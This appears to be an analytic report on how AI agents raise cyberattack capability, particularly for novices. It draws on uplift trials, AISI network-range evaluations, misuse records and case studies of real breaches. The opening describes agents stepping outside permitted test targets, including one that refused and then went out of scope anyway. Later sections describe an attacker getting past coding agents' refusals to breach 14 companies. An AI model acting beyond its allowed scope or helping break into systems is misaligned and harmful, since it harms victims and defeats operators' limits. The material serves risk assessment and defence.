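The experiment provides evidence about reckless use. All the participants had instructions about which machines they could test, but those with AI went outside the permitted targets 505 times in total, compared with 8 times for those without. Four people accounted for 87% of these cases, but the difference remained when Yu and colleagues removed them and their partners from the comparison. In one run, the agent refused to leave the permitted area but later left it anyway. In another, the agent proposed a forbidden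 network as one of several options, the participant chose it, and the agent treated the choice as permission. None of this did any damage because the environment was isolated.

Whether AI lets novices match experts probably depends on how difficult the task is for the AI. In RAND's trial, the harder chains were too difficult for both the novices and the technical participants, even with a chatbot's help, so skill made little visible difference. On Yu and colleagues' network, the agent could do much of the work but not all of it, and a person who knew when to change direction helped a great deal. In RAND's retest, the agent could do everything, and the operator's knowledge of hacking hardly mattered. This hypothesis comes from comparing experiments with different people, models and targets, and nobody has tested it directly. If it is right, AI lets novices match experts on easy targets first,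 while experts keep their advantage on hard ones, and fewer targets remain hard as models improve.

### Agents against simulated companies

Governments have tested agents on much larger practice attacks than RAND's. In April 2026, AISI evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. The tasks test skills in isolation, so to test a whole attack, AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network. A complete takeover of the network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

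Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models in RAND's retest, came next with an average of 16 steps. So an agent that could solve all of RAND's challenges still got only halfway through attacking a small, poorly defended company.

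A newer version of Mythos Preview did better within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Cooling Tower centres on operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. Attacks on these computers are more relevant to catastrophic risk than attacks on offices. But Cooling Tower is also small and undefended, so the result falls far short of showing that a model could disable a working plant.

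AISI tracks the pace of progress by estimating the longest task, measured in an expert's working time, that a model can complete at least 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, revising its November estimate of 8 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend by so much that AISI's tests could barely measure them, since the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a separate study by Lyptus Research, based on 291 tasks, put the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months. The two estimates are fairly close, but neither shows how long the trend will last.

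In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the leading closed models. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished once in ten attempts, while the two strongest models had finished six and seven times.

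The difference was starker on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The test measures how far a model gets towards turning a known flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall but never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 flaws. A single completed run on The Last Ones still shows that a downloadable model can take over a small, weakly defended network by itself once given a way in. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks. The agencies had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison reflects what those models are capable of rather than how the public versions will behave.

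By the end of the year AISI had moved on to better-protected networks. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on the hardest of them, Zero Energy. That result is consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%. The five-hour run was faster than usual. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A jump from no successes to success in every run would be expected when a task is a long chain of steps and a model becomes somewhat more reliable at each.

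### How soon a tested ability becomes downloadable

How soon novices get these abilities depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Estimates of the lag range from 4 to 7 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at 6 to 7 months as of 16 October 2026, based on when the best closed models reached the score of the best open-weight model on its index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Lyptus Research estimated 5.7 months. In July, AISI estimated 4 to 7 months based on the older GLM-5.2, which was about 4 months behind on narrow tasks and nearly 7 months behind on whole networks.

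If the length of task that the best models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a model that is 6 to 7 months behind can handle tasks 36% to 41% as long. That is a substantial handicap at any given time, but by Epoch AI's estimate, a model equal to the Mythos Preview of April 2026 should have been downloadable by October or November.

A result that AISI published on 8 December supports this. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its files in November. On three new networks with stronger security than The Last Ones, it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which represented the frontier of closed models in June, about five months before the files became available. On one of the networks, Doing Life, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 3 out of 10 and Mythos 5 scored 2 out of 10, according to Data Governance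 Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Ten attempts each are too few to show which model is better, or even that the two are very close.

| Network | Model | Complete takeovers | Anyone can download it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | No |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | No |
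| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | Yes |
| Doing Life | Claude Mythos 5 | 2 of 10 | No |
| Doing Life | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 of 10 | Yes |
| Zero Energy | Claude Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro | None | Only Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | No |

The gap has now held on networks with at least some protection, which makes it more plausible that a downloadable model will manage Zero Energy during 2027, though any prediction of the precise month would be unreliable. A gap averaged over many tests hides large differences between skills. Kimi K3, for example, never reached the most serious outcome on ExploitBench. A single test can also show no gap. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of both Anthropic's Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai at first gave that model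 only to selected security partners, so a model can also be announced before the public gets the files.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards once it is public. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, so AISI did not need to remove any. But Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far more than an ordinary computer can hold. To run it, a hobbyist would have to rent powerful machines or pay a company that hosts the model, and either would leave a payment record and give someone else a chance to notice.

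The price of running these models has fallen too. A full-length attempt on The Last Ones cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models. At the developers' advertised prices, it would cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42, roughly the price of a restaurant meal. Breaking into 136,000 organisations, the number in the top category of the British severity scale, would cost about $5.7 million in computing even if every one were as easy as the simulation. Almost no novice could afford that, but a successful criminal group could, and prices may well keep falling.

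### What a practice network leaves out

The most important omission from these tests is an active defender. AISI's early networks had no active defenders and little defensive software, and a model was not penalized for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but still no human or AI defenders. Detection could matter a great deal, because Britain's NCSC found in March 2026 that attacks by the models then available tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect (cited in Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*).

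Newer models may not be much better at evading detection. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the AI security testing company Irregular, gives the model a perfect average score on individual challenges in simulated network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws. The model scored 52% on evading detection, practically the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but not in fully hardened ones. If stealth is improving more slowly than the ability to break in, tests without defenders will increasingly overstate the danger of an unattended agent to a company that monitors its network. These tests may be more accurate for the many small organisations that have nobody monitoring theirs.

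Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can detect and counter attacks. They warn that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on how skilled the defenders are. Defenders would also have AI, and a test with only an attacker cannot measure how much AI helps them.

Simulated companies differ from real ones in other ways, some of which may make the simulation harder to attack. The Last Ones gives the attacker initial access to the network and contains a deliberate path to the end, neither of which a real attacker can count on. Zero Energy contains no such path, but it is small and keeps everything on its own premises, whereas most organisations now use cloud services to manage logins and security. It also has no real users and no neglected old systems. Such systems and careless employees help attackers, so a typical company could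 be easier to break into in some respects.

An attacker on the internet can also choose among millions of targets and move on from any that are hard to break into, while an agent in a test has only one network to attack. Attackers can spend more on computing too, and AISI expected Mythos Preview to do better with a larger computing budget. AISI says that human guidance could improve the results on Zero Energy. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker on Zero Energy, so the uplift for a novice is unknown even where an agent did well alone.

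None of the participants in these experiments risked arrest. RAND's novices could try whatever they liked, and Yu and colleagues' testers were paid to take part. Real attackers have to hide their identity throughout an attack, and an agent that leaves traces everywhere may expose someone who does not know which traces matter. Fear of prosecution also stops some people from trying at all. A test that removes this fear can estimate how many people could complete an attack, but it provides little evidence about how many would attempt one.

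The tests also end too early to measure harm. On Zero Energy, a run ended once the model gained administrative control of one part of the network. A thief would still need to find something valuable, remove it unnoticed and sell it, or persuade the victim to pay a ransom and then launder the money. Someone who only wants to cause damage can skip most of these steps, but causing lasting damage would take more than gaining control, because many organisations can restore their systems from backups. None of these experiments tested how well a victim recovers.

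## What records of many AI-assisted attacks show

Records of real misuse show what people attempt on their own initiative, whereas participants in an experiment have agreed to attempt an attack. In 2026 most of these records came from AI companies that monitor their own users, security firms that investigate break-ins, and people who collect published reports. These sources count different things (accounts, software flaws and news stories), so their figures are hard to compare, and none covers all attacks.

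### The accounts Anthropic banned

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studies 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. Guru and colleagues chose banned accounts with enough detail to compare with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do at each stage of an attack, and matched 13,873 observations to it. The 832 are therefore not a random sample of misuse, or even of the accounts that Anthropic banned.

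Most of these people used AI to prepare attacks. Two thirds of the accounts (560) used it to write malicious software, and nearly as many used it to disguise files or code. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which is moving from the first machine an attacker controls to others on the same network. Together, lateral movement, gaining higher privileges, removing data and causing damage made up 8.7% of all observations.

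This is a little surprising, because 80% of the accounts had used Claude Code, the programming agent that later solved all of RAND's practice challenges. Claude Code could carry out actions itself, but the attackers mostly asked it to write programs. Timing may explain part of this, since the study ended just before RAND's test, and for most of the year Claude Code ran on weaker models. Attackers may also have turned to other models for the later stages, and Anthropic would see only the requests sent to Claude. Cybersecurity Dive mentions a Chinese espionage group whose software could send requests to Claude, Google's Gemini or OpenAI's Codex.

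### A score that measures concern

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts:

- Threat (up to 35 points) covers the person's intent, technical skill and efforts to avoid detection.
- Vulnerability (up to 35) covers how much the model could help with the request, and how far the chosen interface lets it act automatically.
- Impact (up to 30) covers the actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement.

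Security risk formulas ordinarily multiply threat, vulnerability and impact. This works for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack that lacks any one of the three fails. Anthropic instead wanted to know which accounts deserve attention, and multiplication can miss some of them. Guru and colleagues imagine an inexperienced user who experiments with a programming agent and unintentionally produces a working attack that can spread by itself. Multiplication would give this user a risk of zero because the user has no harmful intent. It would also give zero for someone who has written working malware but has no known victim yet. Addition gives both a score above zero. The first case is hypothetical, but it describes a reckless user well, and few other measures of cyber risk would register such a person at all.

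Guru and colleagues acknowledge that a high score does not predict a successful attack. The total alone also cannot show whether an attacker is a beginner who gets a lot of help from AI or an expert who gets little. In an invented example, a beginner who scores 5 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 20 for impact has the same total, 55, as an expert who scores 30, 15 and 10.

The 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues found no better marker of a high-risk user than this use of AI. The scoring method may partly explain the connection, since someone working inside a victim's network has more impact to score.

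### The rise from 33% to 56%

The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers run more sophisticated operations more easily. Some of the detailed findings are consistent with this. Use of AI to look for user accounts on a network rose by 8.9% and its use to remove data automatically rose by 6.2%, while its use to develop attack tools fell by 12%. The researchers also saw more people of low and moderate skill using the models in live operations.

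These shifts are much smaller than the headline figure, and the median account used AI for 16 of the catalogue's techniques in both halves of the year. The share of accounts above a fixed score can rise sharply when scores rise only slightly. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average increase of about 6 points would raise the share from 33.5% to 56.1%. Part of the score also depends on what the model can do, and Claude improved during the year, so the same request from the same person might have earned more points in March 2026 than in March 2025.

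Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed to the rise. If the mix of users had stayed the same, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times better at finding higher-risk accounts, relative to low-risk ones, to explain the whole rise. That seems a lot for six months, so some of the rise is probably real. But the study also required detailed evidence about each account, and people who use an agent for long operations presumably leave more of it. Anthropic has since adjusted its detection systems to find the highest-risk users, so a second study could show a further rise even if attackers had changed nothing.

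### Skill and risk

Guru and colleagues also tested whether more skilled people posed more risk. They removed technical skill from the risk score, so as not to compare it with itself, and found that skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28), explaining about 8% of its variation. The number of techniques that a person used AI for was about as weakly correlated with risk (r = 0.27). The highest-scoring actor, a group that ran an espionage campaign with Claude, used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts.

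The correlation between skill and danger could be weak because AI lets beginners do what only experts could do before, but there are other possible explanations. Claude graded each person's skill from their prompts and use of tools, and errors in those grades would make any real connection look weaker. The sample also includes only banned accounts, so it leaves out unskilled people with harmless requests and may miss skilled attackers who split an operation into innocent-looking requests. Leaving out both groups would make skill look less closely tied to danger than it is.

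### A ledger of published incidents

The security writer Daniel Miessler has built a public list, *AI Hacking Incidents*, of attacks in which the attackers used AI or are credibly suspected of using it. The list had 289 entries on 17 November 2026.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to 17 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 5 | 27 | 80 | 177 |
| AI ran the attack, wholly or partly | 0 | 0 | 13 | 79 |

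AI ran the attack on its own in 25 of the 289 incidents, was semi-autonomous in 67, and assisted a human in 197. AI did at least part of the attacking in 16% of the incidents in 2025 and 45% in 2026. This looks very different from Anthropic's finding that few people used AI inside a network. Anthropic's study ended in March 2026, before the best agents were available, whereas the ledger runs to November. The ledger also depends on what people choose to publish, and an attack run by AI is more newsworthy than one in which somebody used a chatbot to tidy up a program.

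Each entry has a grade for the evidence that the attackers used AI:

- 146 are "confirmed", meaning that the model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states it and has evidence such as recovered prompts.
- 110 are "strong", meaning that a credible firm or agency infers it from traces such as AI-written code.
- 33 are "suspected", because the evidence is thin or second-hand, or rests on the attacker's own claim.

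The grades do not measure damage. For example, one confirmed entry is a 2024 attempt to impersonate the chief executive of LastPass, a password-storage company, with a cloned voice. The grades can also make the evidence look more independent than it is. About four out of five entries rest on a single account of what happened. Of these, 201 had one independent publisher and 31 came from incident databases alone. Only 57 incidents had two or more independent publishers.

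The entries also vary in kind. All five from 2023 are cases of faked voices or faces, mostly frauds, and none required AI to break into a computer. Five of the 27 from 2024 are about groups that used ChatGPT and date from February, which suggests that they came from a single disclosure. If so, nearly a fifth of that year's entries came from one announcement. The growth from 5 to 177 entries therefore reflects more attacks, more kinds of attack, and more companies that look for AI use in attacks and publish what they find.

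Miessler (2026) acknowledges in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* that he has missed some incidents and got others wrong. MIT, which tracks AI incidents of all kinds, warns that voluntary reporting inevitably brings some sampling bias. The number of missing cases could be very large. The ledger lists 80 AI-assisted incidents worldwide in 2025, less than a fifth of the number of incidents of every kind that the NCSC helped with in Britain in a year. The ledger cannot show whether attackers seldom used AI that year or investigators seldom noticed and reported it.

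Miessler also keeps an index of 154 free programs that connect an AI model to hacking tools. Fourteen of the programs have turned up in real attacks, by 26 groups, and seven of the programs have been linked to a confirmed breach.

### Google's reports through 2026

Google's Threat Intelligence Group has published a report on attackers' use of AI every few months. The group draws on break-ins that Google's consultants investigate as well as on misuse of Gemini, so it has more evidence than a provider that can observe only its own users. The reports describe a steady progression, though the early ones overlap. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published in November 2025, reported a new phase in which attackers deployed malware that uses AI while it runs. The next edition, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, made the more modest claim that attackers had become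 more productive in late 2025 by using AI to study targets, deceive people and write malware.

In May, Google wrote of AI use on an "industrial scale" and reported the first zero-day attack program that it believed criminals had developed with AI. It also said that attackers, like everybody else, still used AI most often for research and troubleshooting. The September edition, subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy", focused more on agents. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, said then that one could assume all threat actors were using AI in some capacity. His statement is a working assumption for defenders, not a measurement of how many attackers use AI.

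The latest edition, from 16 November, has the strongest language, with Google saying in the title that agentic activity "crosses a significant threshold". Mancini (2026), in *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'*, reports that attackers have set AI to scan software updates continuously, work out which flaw each update repairs, and build an attack on anyone who has not installed it. Google says this happens without human involvement. Yet its analysts put the overall threat at "Stage 5", which they define as AI carrying out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. So these attacks are automated, but somebody still chooses to start them. Hultquist added that the attacks use no groundbreaking methods and exploit known, unrepaired problems faster and on a larger scale. The NCSC reached much the same view that month.

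The series is good evidence that the most advanced attackers have moved from asking AI for help to letting it act. It is weaker evidence about the typical attack, because Google selects notable cases rather than sampling. Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report* surveys breaches of every kind and would be a natural check on this, but Anthropic supplied 11 months of its account data for the 2026 edition. The report cannot independently confirm Anthropic's findings where it relies on that data.

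### Counts of exploited flaws

Google also counts the software flaws that attackers exploit, which gives a roughly consistent time series. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, and thought the numbers were stabilising. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, extended the count to August.

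| | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited zero-days, monthly average | 8 | 11 |
| All exploited flaws, monthly average | 10.5 | 18 |
| Exploited flaws that Google rates high-risk, total | 28 | 75 |

Zero-days rose from 8 a month in 2025 to an average of 11, an increase of nearly 40%, which *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) understates by calling it marginal. Eight months at the 2025 rate would bring about 60 zero-days, and eight months at 11 a month brings 88. Chance would rarely produce so large a difference if each zero-day were independent. But a single campaign can use several, so they come in clusters, which makes a large difference by chance more likely.

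Google does not attribute the rise in zero-days to AI. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026) reports that the company thinks exploitation has increased because attackers quickly turn serious flaws into attacks, "rather than a flood of new zero-days". More than half of the increase came from flaws that were already public, where the number exploited rose from roughly 3 a month to 7. For these flaws, Google says only that it is "possible" that attackers find it easier or more efficient to use AI to analyse patches and published flaws. The article's headline, in which AI "fuels exploitation", is stronger than Google's claim.

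An increase in disclosed flaws could explain at least some of the rise. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that the number of newly disclosed flaws doubled from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited only about one in 431 of those disclosed this year. If that proportion stayed the same while disclosures doubled, the number of exploited flaws would double too, even if no attacker used AI. AI might still have caused the rise indirectly, because researchers use it to find flaws. Half of the flaws that Google thinks AI found let an attacker run programs on the target, compared with 26% of the rest. In one case, an AI research agent found a flaw in remote-access software, and six groups of attackers were exploiting it within a week of the flaw's publication.

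Other companies' counts do not show the same surge. Cyber Daily reports that the security firm Rapid7 also found that disclosures of high-severity flaws had doubled in a year, from 4,268 to 8,539, but the number of flaws confirmed as exploited had fallen slightly, to 40. Recorded Future's *August 2026 CVE Landscape* (2026) lists 73 flaws that organisations should repair urgently, 14% fewer than in July. The three firms use different definitions, and a single month's fall means little. But a rise found by one company and not another is a poor basis for claims about how AI has affected attackers worldwide.

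Even a perfect count of exploited flaws would not include the number of victims. A flaw that a spy uses once against one ministry adds one to the total, and so does a flaw that criminals use against 100,000 companies. Only the second matters for judging whether attacks are getting larger, and the count does not distinguish it from the first.

### Who stays out of the records

AI companies cannot see what people do with open-weight models, and attackers are likely to turn to these models after being refused elsewhere. Google, for example, did not think Gemini had written the zero-day attack program in its May report. It recognised AI's work only from the code, which contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity rating. A more careful criminal would have deleted both, so investigators who rely on such traces will catch careless users of AI more often than careful ones.

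The number of accounts may also differ from the number of attackers. In the same report, Google describes automated systems that register accounts in bulk, switch between them to exploit free trials, and resell anonymous access to the best models. One attacker could therefore hold several of Anthropic's 832 accounts, or many customers of one reseller could appear as a single user. Either would distort the percentages, and nobody knows which is more common.

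Most of the organisations that publish these records also sell tools for defence. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), the announcement of the November report, advertises a product that uses Gemini to defend against such attacks. Anthropic sells models to defenders, though a report about criminals using Claude is unflattering to the company. A commercial interest does not make the findings false, and Rapid7, which also sells security products, published figures that make the danger look smaller. The interest probably affects emphasis more, such as whether a company leads with "autonomous attacks" or with the absence of new methods.

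### Novices in the records

The records show, as the experiments could not, that some people with little skill attempt real attacks with AI. Anthropic saw more of them working in live operations as the year went on. Guru and colleagues describe this increase but give no number for it, so their account shows little more than its direction.

The records are much weaker evidence of how often novices succeed. A provider can see a novice's failed attempt, but Miessler's ledger will seldom include it, because failed break-ins are rarely reported. An estimate of novices' success rate based on published incidents would therefore be far too high. Counting every banned account as an attack would also overstate the number of attacks, since many of the account holders were still writing programs when Anthropic stopped them.

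Novice attackers are also getting harder to recognise. Investigators usually judge attackers by the quality of their tools and the range of their techniques. The median banned account used AI for 16 techniques, and Guru and colleagues say that five years ago that range might have suggested a mature, well-funded operation. A victim's investigators might now mistake a beginner with a good AI agent for a professional. If that happens often, incident reports will undercount novices, even though careless users are the easiest to catch.

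Providers are better placed to judge an attacker's skill because they can read the attacker's questions. Someone who has to ask what an error message means is probably not an expert, however polished the resulting attack looks. Anthropic already grades each user's skill, so it could publish how many low-skill accounts got into a real network in each half of the year, and how many had a confirmed victim. Those two numbers would be more informative about novices than the rise from 33% to 56%.

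## Cases of individual attackers and what they achieved

Individual cases can provide details that totals leave out, because investigators sometimes recover everything an attacker typed, or arrest and question the suspect. Three cases from 2026 drew wide attention as examples of what one person with AI can do. One attacker was in Seoul, another was probably in Ethiopia, and the third is known only as a Chinese speaker.

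### Ninety organisations in South Korea

On 26 October 2026, police in Seoul announced that they had caught seven people who had allegedly broken into about 90 organisations. According to Yonhap's *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026), the group took 8.2 million personal and internal records, starting in September 2025. *AI로 개인정보 90곳 해킹…820만건 빼내고 "돈 안 주면 유출" 협박까지* (최, 2026) reports that the alleged ringleader, a 32-year-old man, did the hacking and sent threatening emails, while accomplices phoned and texted the victims to demand money. The group threatened to publish the data and reminded companies that a leak could bring fines and lawsuits. All of this is the police's account, which they passed to prosecutors on 23 October.

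The victims included hospitals, universities, private academies, golf courses and subsidiaries of large companies. Most of the stolen data came from a few of them. *'모두의 AI 해킹' 시대 왔나…개인정보 820만건 탈취 일당 덜미* (박, 2026) lists 3.22 million records from three insurance sellers (39% of the 8.2 million total), 1.43 million from three funeral companies, 1.2 million from 21 golf courses (15%) and 990,000 from 12 academies. Some of the academies' records contained sensitive information about children.

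The scheme made almost no money. The group demanded 360 million won (about $272,000) from 38 companies, an average of roughly $7,200 each. Only one company paid, and it sent 300,000 won (about $227), less than 0.1% of the total demanded. The Korean reports make clear that 38 is the number of companies that received demands, although Yonhap's English report says that the 38 "suffered losses", which could suggest that they all paid.

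The group's true income may be higher. Only 15 of the roughly 90 organisations had reported a break-in, and those that did not might also have concealed a payment. 최 reports that the police are looking for such payments and attribute the group's low income to how quickly they acted. But even if all 38 companies had paid in full, the total would be about 1/25,000 of the loss that defines the top category on the British severity scale.

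The ringleader used conventional hacking software for about a year before he began using AI agents at the end of August 2026. 何 (2026), in *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資*, reports that he then broke into 60 companies in 44 days, from 31 August to 13 October.

### From 2.5 break-ins a month to 41

If 60 of the 90 break-ins happened in those 44 days, the other 30 happened in the preceding 12 months. The two rates are

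- before: 30 ÷ 12 = 2.5 break-ins a month
- after: 60 ÷ 44 × 30.4 ≈ 41 break-ins a month

The rate rose almost 17-fold, the most striking figure in any of the cases. But the figure compares one man's rate in two periods, and AI was not the only thing that changed between them.

By the end of August he had spent a year attacking Korean companies, so he had more practice than when he began. 박 reports that his attacks also became indiscriminate once he relied on AI, and an attacker who tries more targets will get into more of them. Agents presumably made it practical to try so many, in which case part of this change is an effect of AI. But he could also have become less selective without them.

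His circumstances also changed when police arrested five of his accomplices between July and September. With fewer people left to chase payments, he may have spent more of his own time breaking in, or he may have hurried because he expected to be arrested next.

The counts are uneven. Police reconstructed the break-ins from seized equipment and the ringleader's account, and they probably found a fuller trail for the agent's attacks a few weeks earlier than for the manual attacks a year earlier. The counts also stop on 13 October, the day police searched his home, so nobody can tell whether he had used up the easiest targets and would have slowed down, or was still getting faster.

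It is hard to believe that missing records alone explain the rise, because he would have had to make about 500 break-ins in the first year and the police would have had to miss about 470 of them. If the police missed half of the early break-ins, the increase would still be eightfold. If practice and longer hours then doubled his output, AI would still have to account for a factor of about four. So the agents probably caused a large part of the rise. However, the figure of 17 is not an estimate of how much they would increase someone else's output. Estimating that would require a comparison group like the one in RAND's trial, and participants who had not already broken into 30 organisations.

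### An amateur with other people's agents

The man who broke into at least 14 companies, in a case made public in June 2026, looks much more like a real beginner. The evidence about him is also unusually direct. He had copied his AI agents onto someone else's server. The owner noticed the intrusion, downloaded the attacker's entire working folder and gave it to OALABS, a security research group. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the folder held over 1,000 recorded sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, including his instructions.

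The researchers could therefore separate the attacker's work from the agent's. He gave short, vague orders, and the agent looked for weaknesses, wrote the attack programs and collected the data. OALABS concluded that the agent supplied "much of the structure and technical execution" that he seemed to lack. *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026) adds that his instructions were full of typos and that he used Claude Opus rather than Anthropic's stronger models.

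He probably paid little or nothing for this help. The agent had belonged to a software developer, and the folder contained several other stolen copies, so he seems to have regularly used other people's agents. This is a small reason to doubt that he was a complete beginner, since he had to get into other people's machines to take the copies. The stolen agents may have helped with that too, but somebody had to obtain the first one without them.

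He had no plan for what to do with the data. The agent drafted a report on each successful break-in with an estimate of what the stolen data might be worth, and he asked it how to make money from the data. The agents refused only ten times in more than 1,000 sessions, mostly at this stage, and he got past most of the refusals. He eventually received a list of suggestions, but the sessions contain no sign that he earned anything. Kashif reports that he also tried to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency and failed.

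The case is stronger evidence than any experiment that a person of little skill can use an agent to break into real companies. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens. OALABS found him because a server owner was alert, and nobody knows how many similar people chose a server whose owner was not paying attention, or how many tried and failed.

### A hundred companies for $5,000

Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) describes how Snorre Fagerland, a security researcher at the Norwegian-led firm NorForge, watched a single Chinese-speaking hacker break into websites belonging to more than 100 companies. Colliander's *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag* (2026) says that AI agents did almost all of the work, and names the machinery makers Deere and Cummins and the appliance maker SharkNinja among the companies. Most of the targets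 were online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan.

The campaign began on 25 September 2026, and in about three weeks the agents tried more than 1,200 sites. They breached roughly one company for every 12 sites they tried. The researchers estimated the total cost at about $5,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026). That is about $4 for each site tried, or $50 for each company breached, including the cost of failed attempts.

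The $50 is close to the $42 that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost in the AI Security Institute's tests. The match is partly a coincidence, since a shop's website and a simulated company network are different targets, but it suggests that costs measured in the laboratory are not far below those of real attacks.

A low success rate hardly matters when each attempt costs $4. An expert who failed at 11 companies out of 12 would have wasted weeks, but this operator could leave the agents to move on to the next company. Stopping 92% of attempts would be good protection for any single shop, but the operator still had 100 victims.

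The campaign was still small compared with a mass attack. At the same pace, one operator would need around 80 years to reach 136,000 organisations, the number in the top category of the British scale. A thousand such operators would need about a month, and anyone with more money could run more agents at once. But the top category also requires heavy losses, and EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026) notes that Reuters could not establish whether the operator had taken any data.

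### What experienced attackers did with the same help

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed the best-known skilled operation, which it had detected in September and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic says the attackers used AI to carry out the attacks as well as to advise on them. They targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

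Victim counts are a poor way to compare the amateur with a state. The amateur's 14 companies may be more victims than the state had, but spies choose targets for what they hold, and those targets tend to be well defended. Ransom payments can't measure spies' success either.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an operation that Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state espionage. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The attackers stole the full contents of mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components, as well as the complete software kit for a drone's vision system. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. AI did much of the work, and the human operator stepped in mainly to adjust it.

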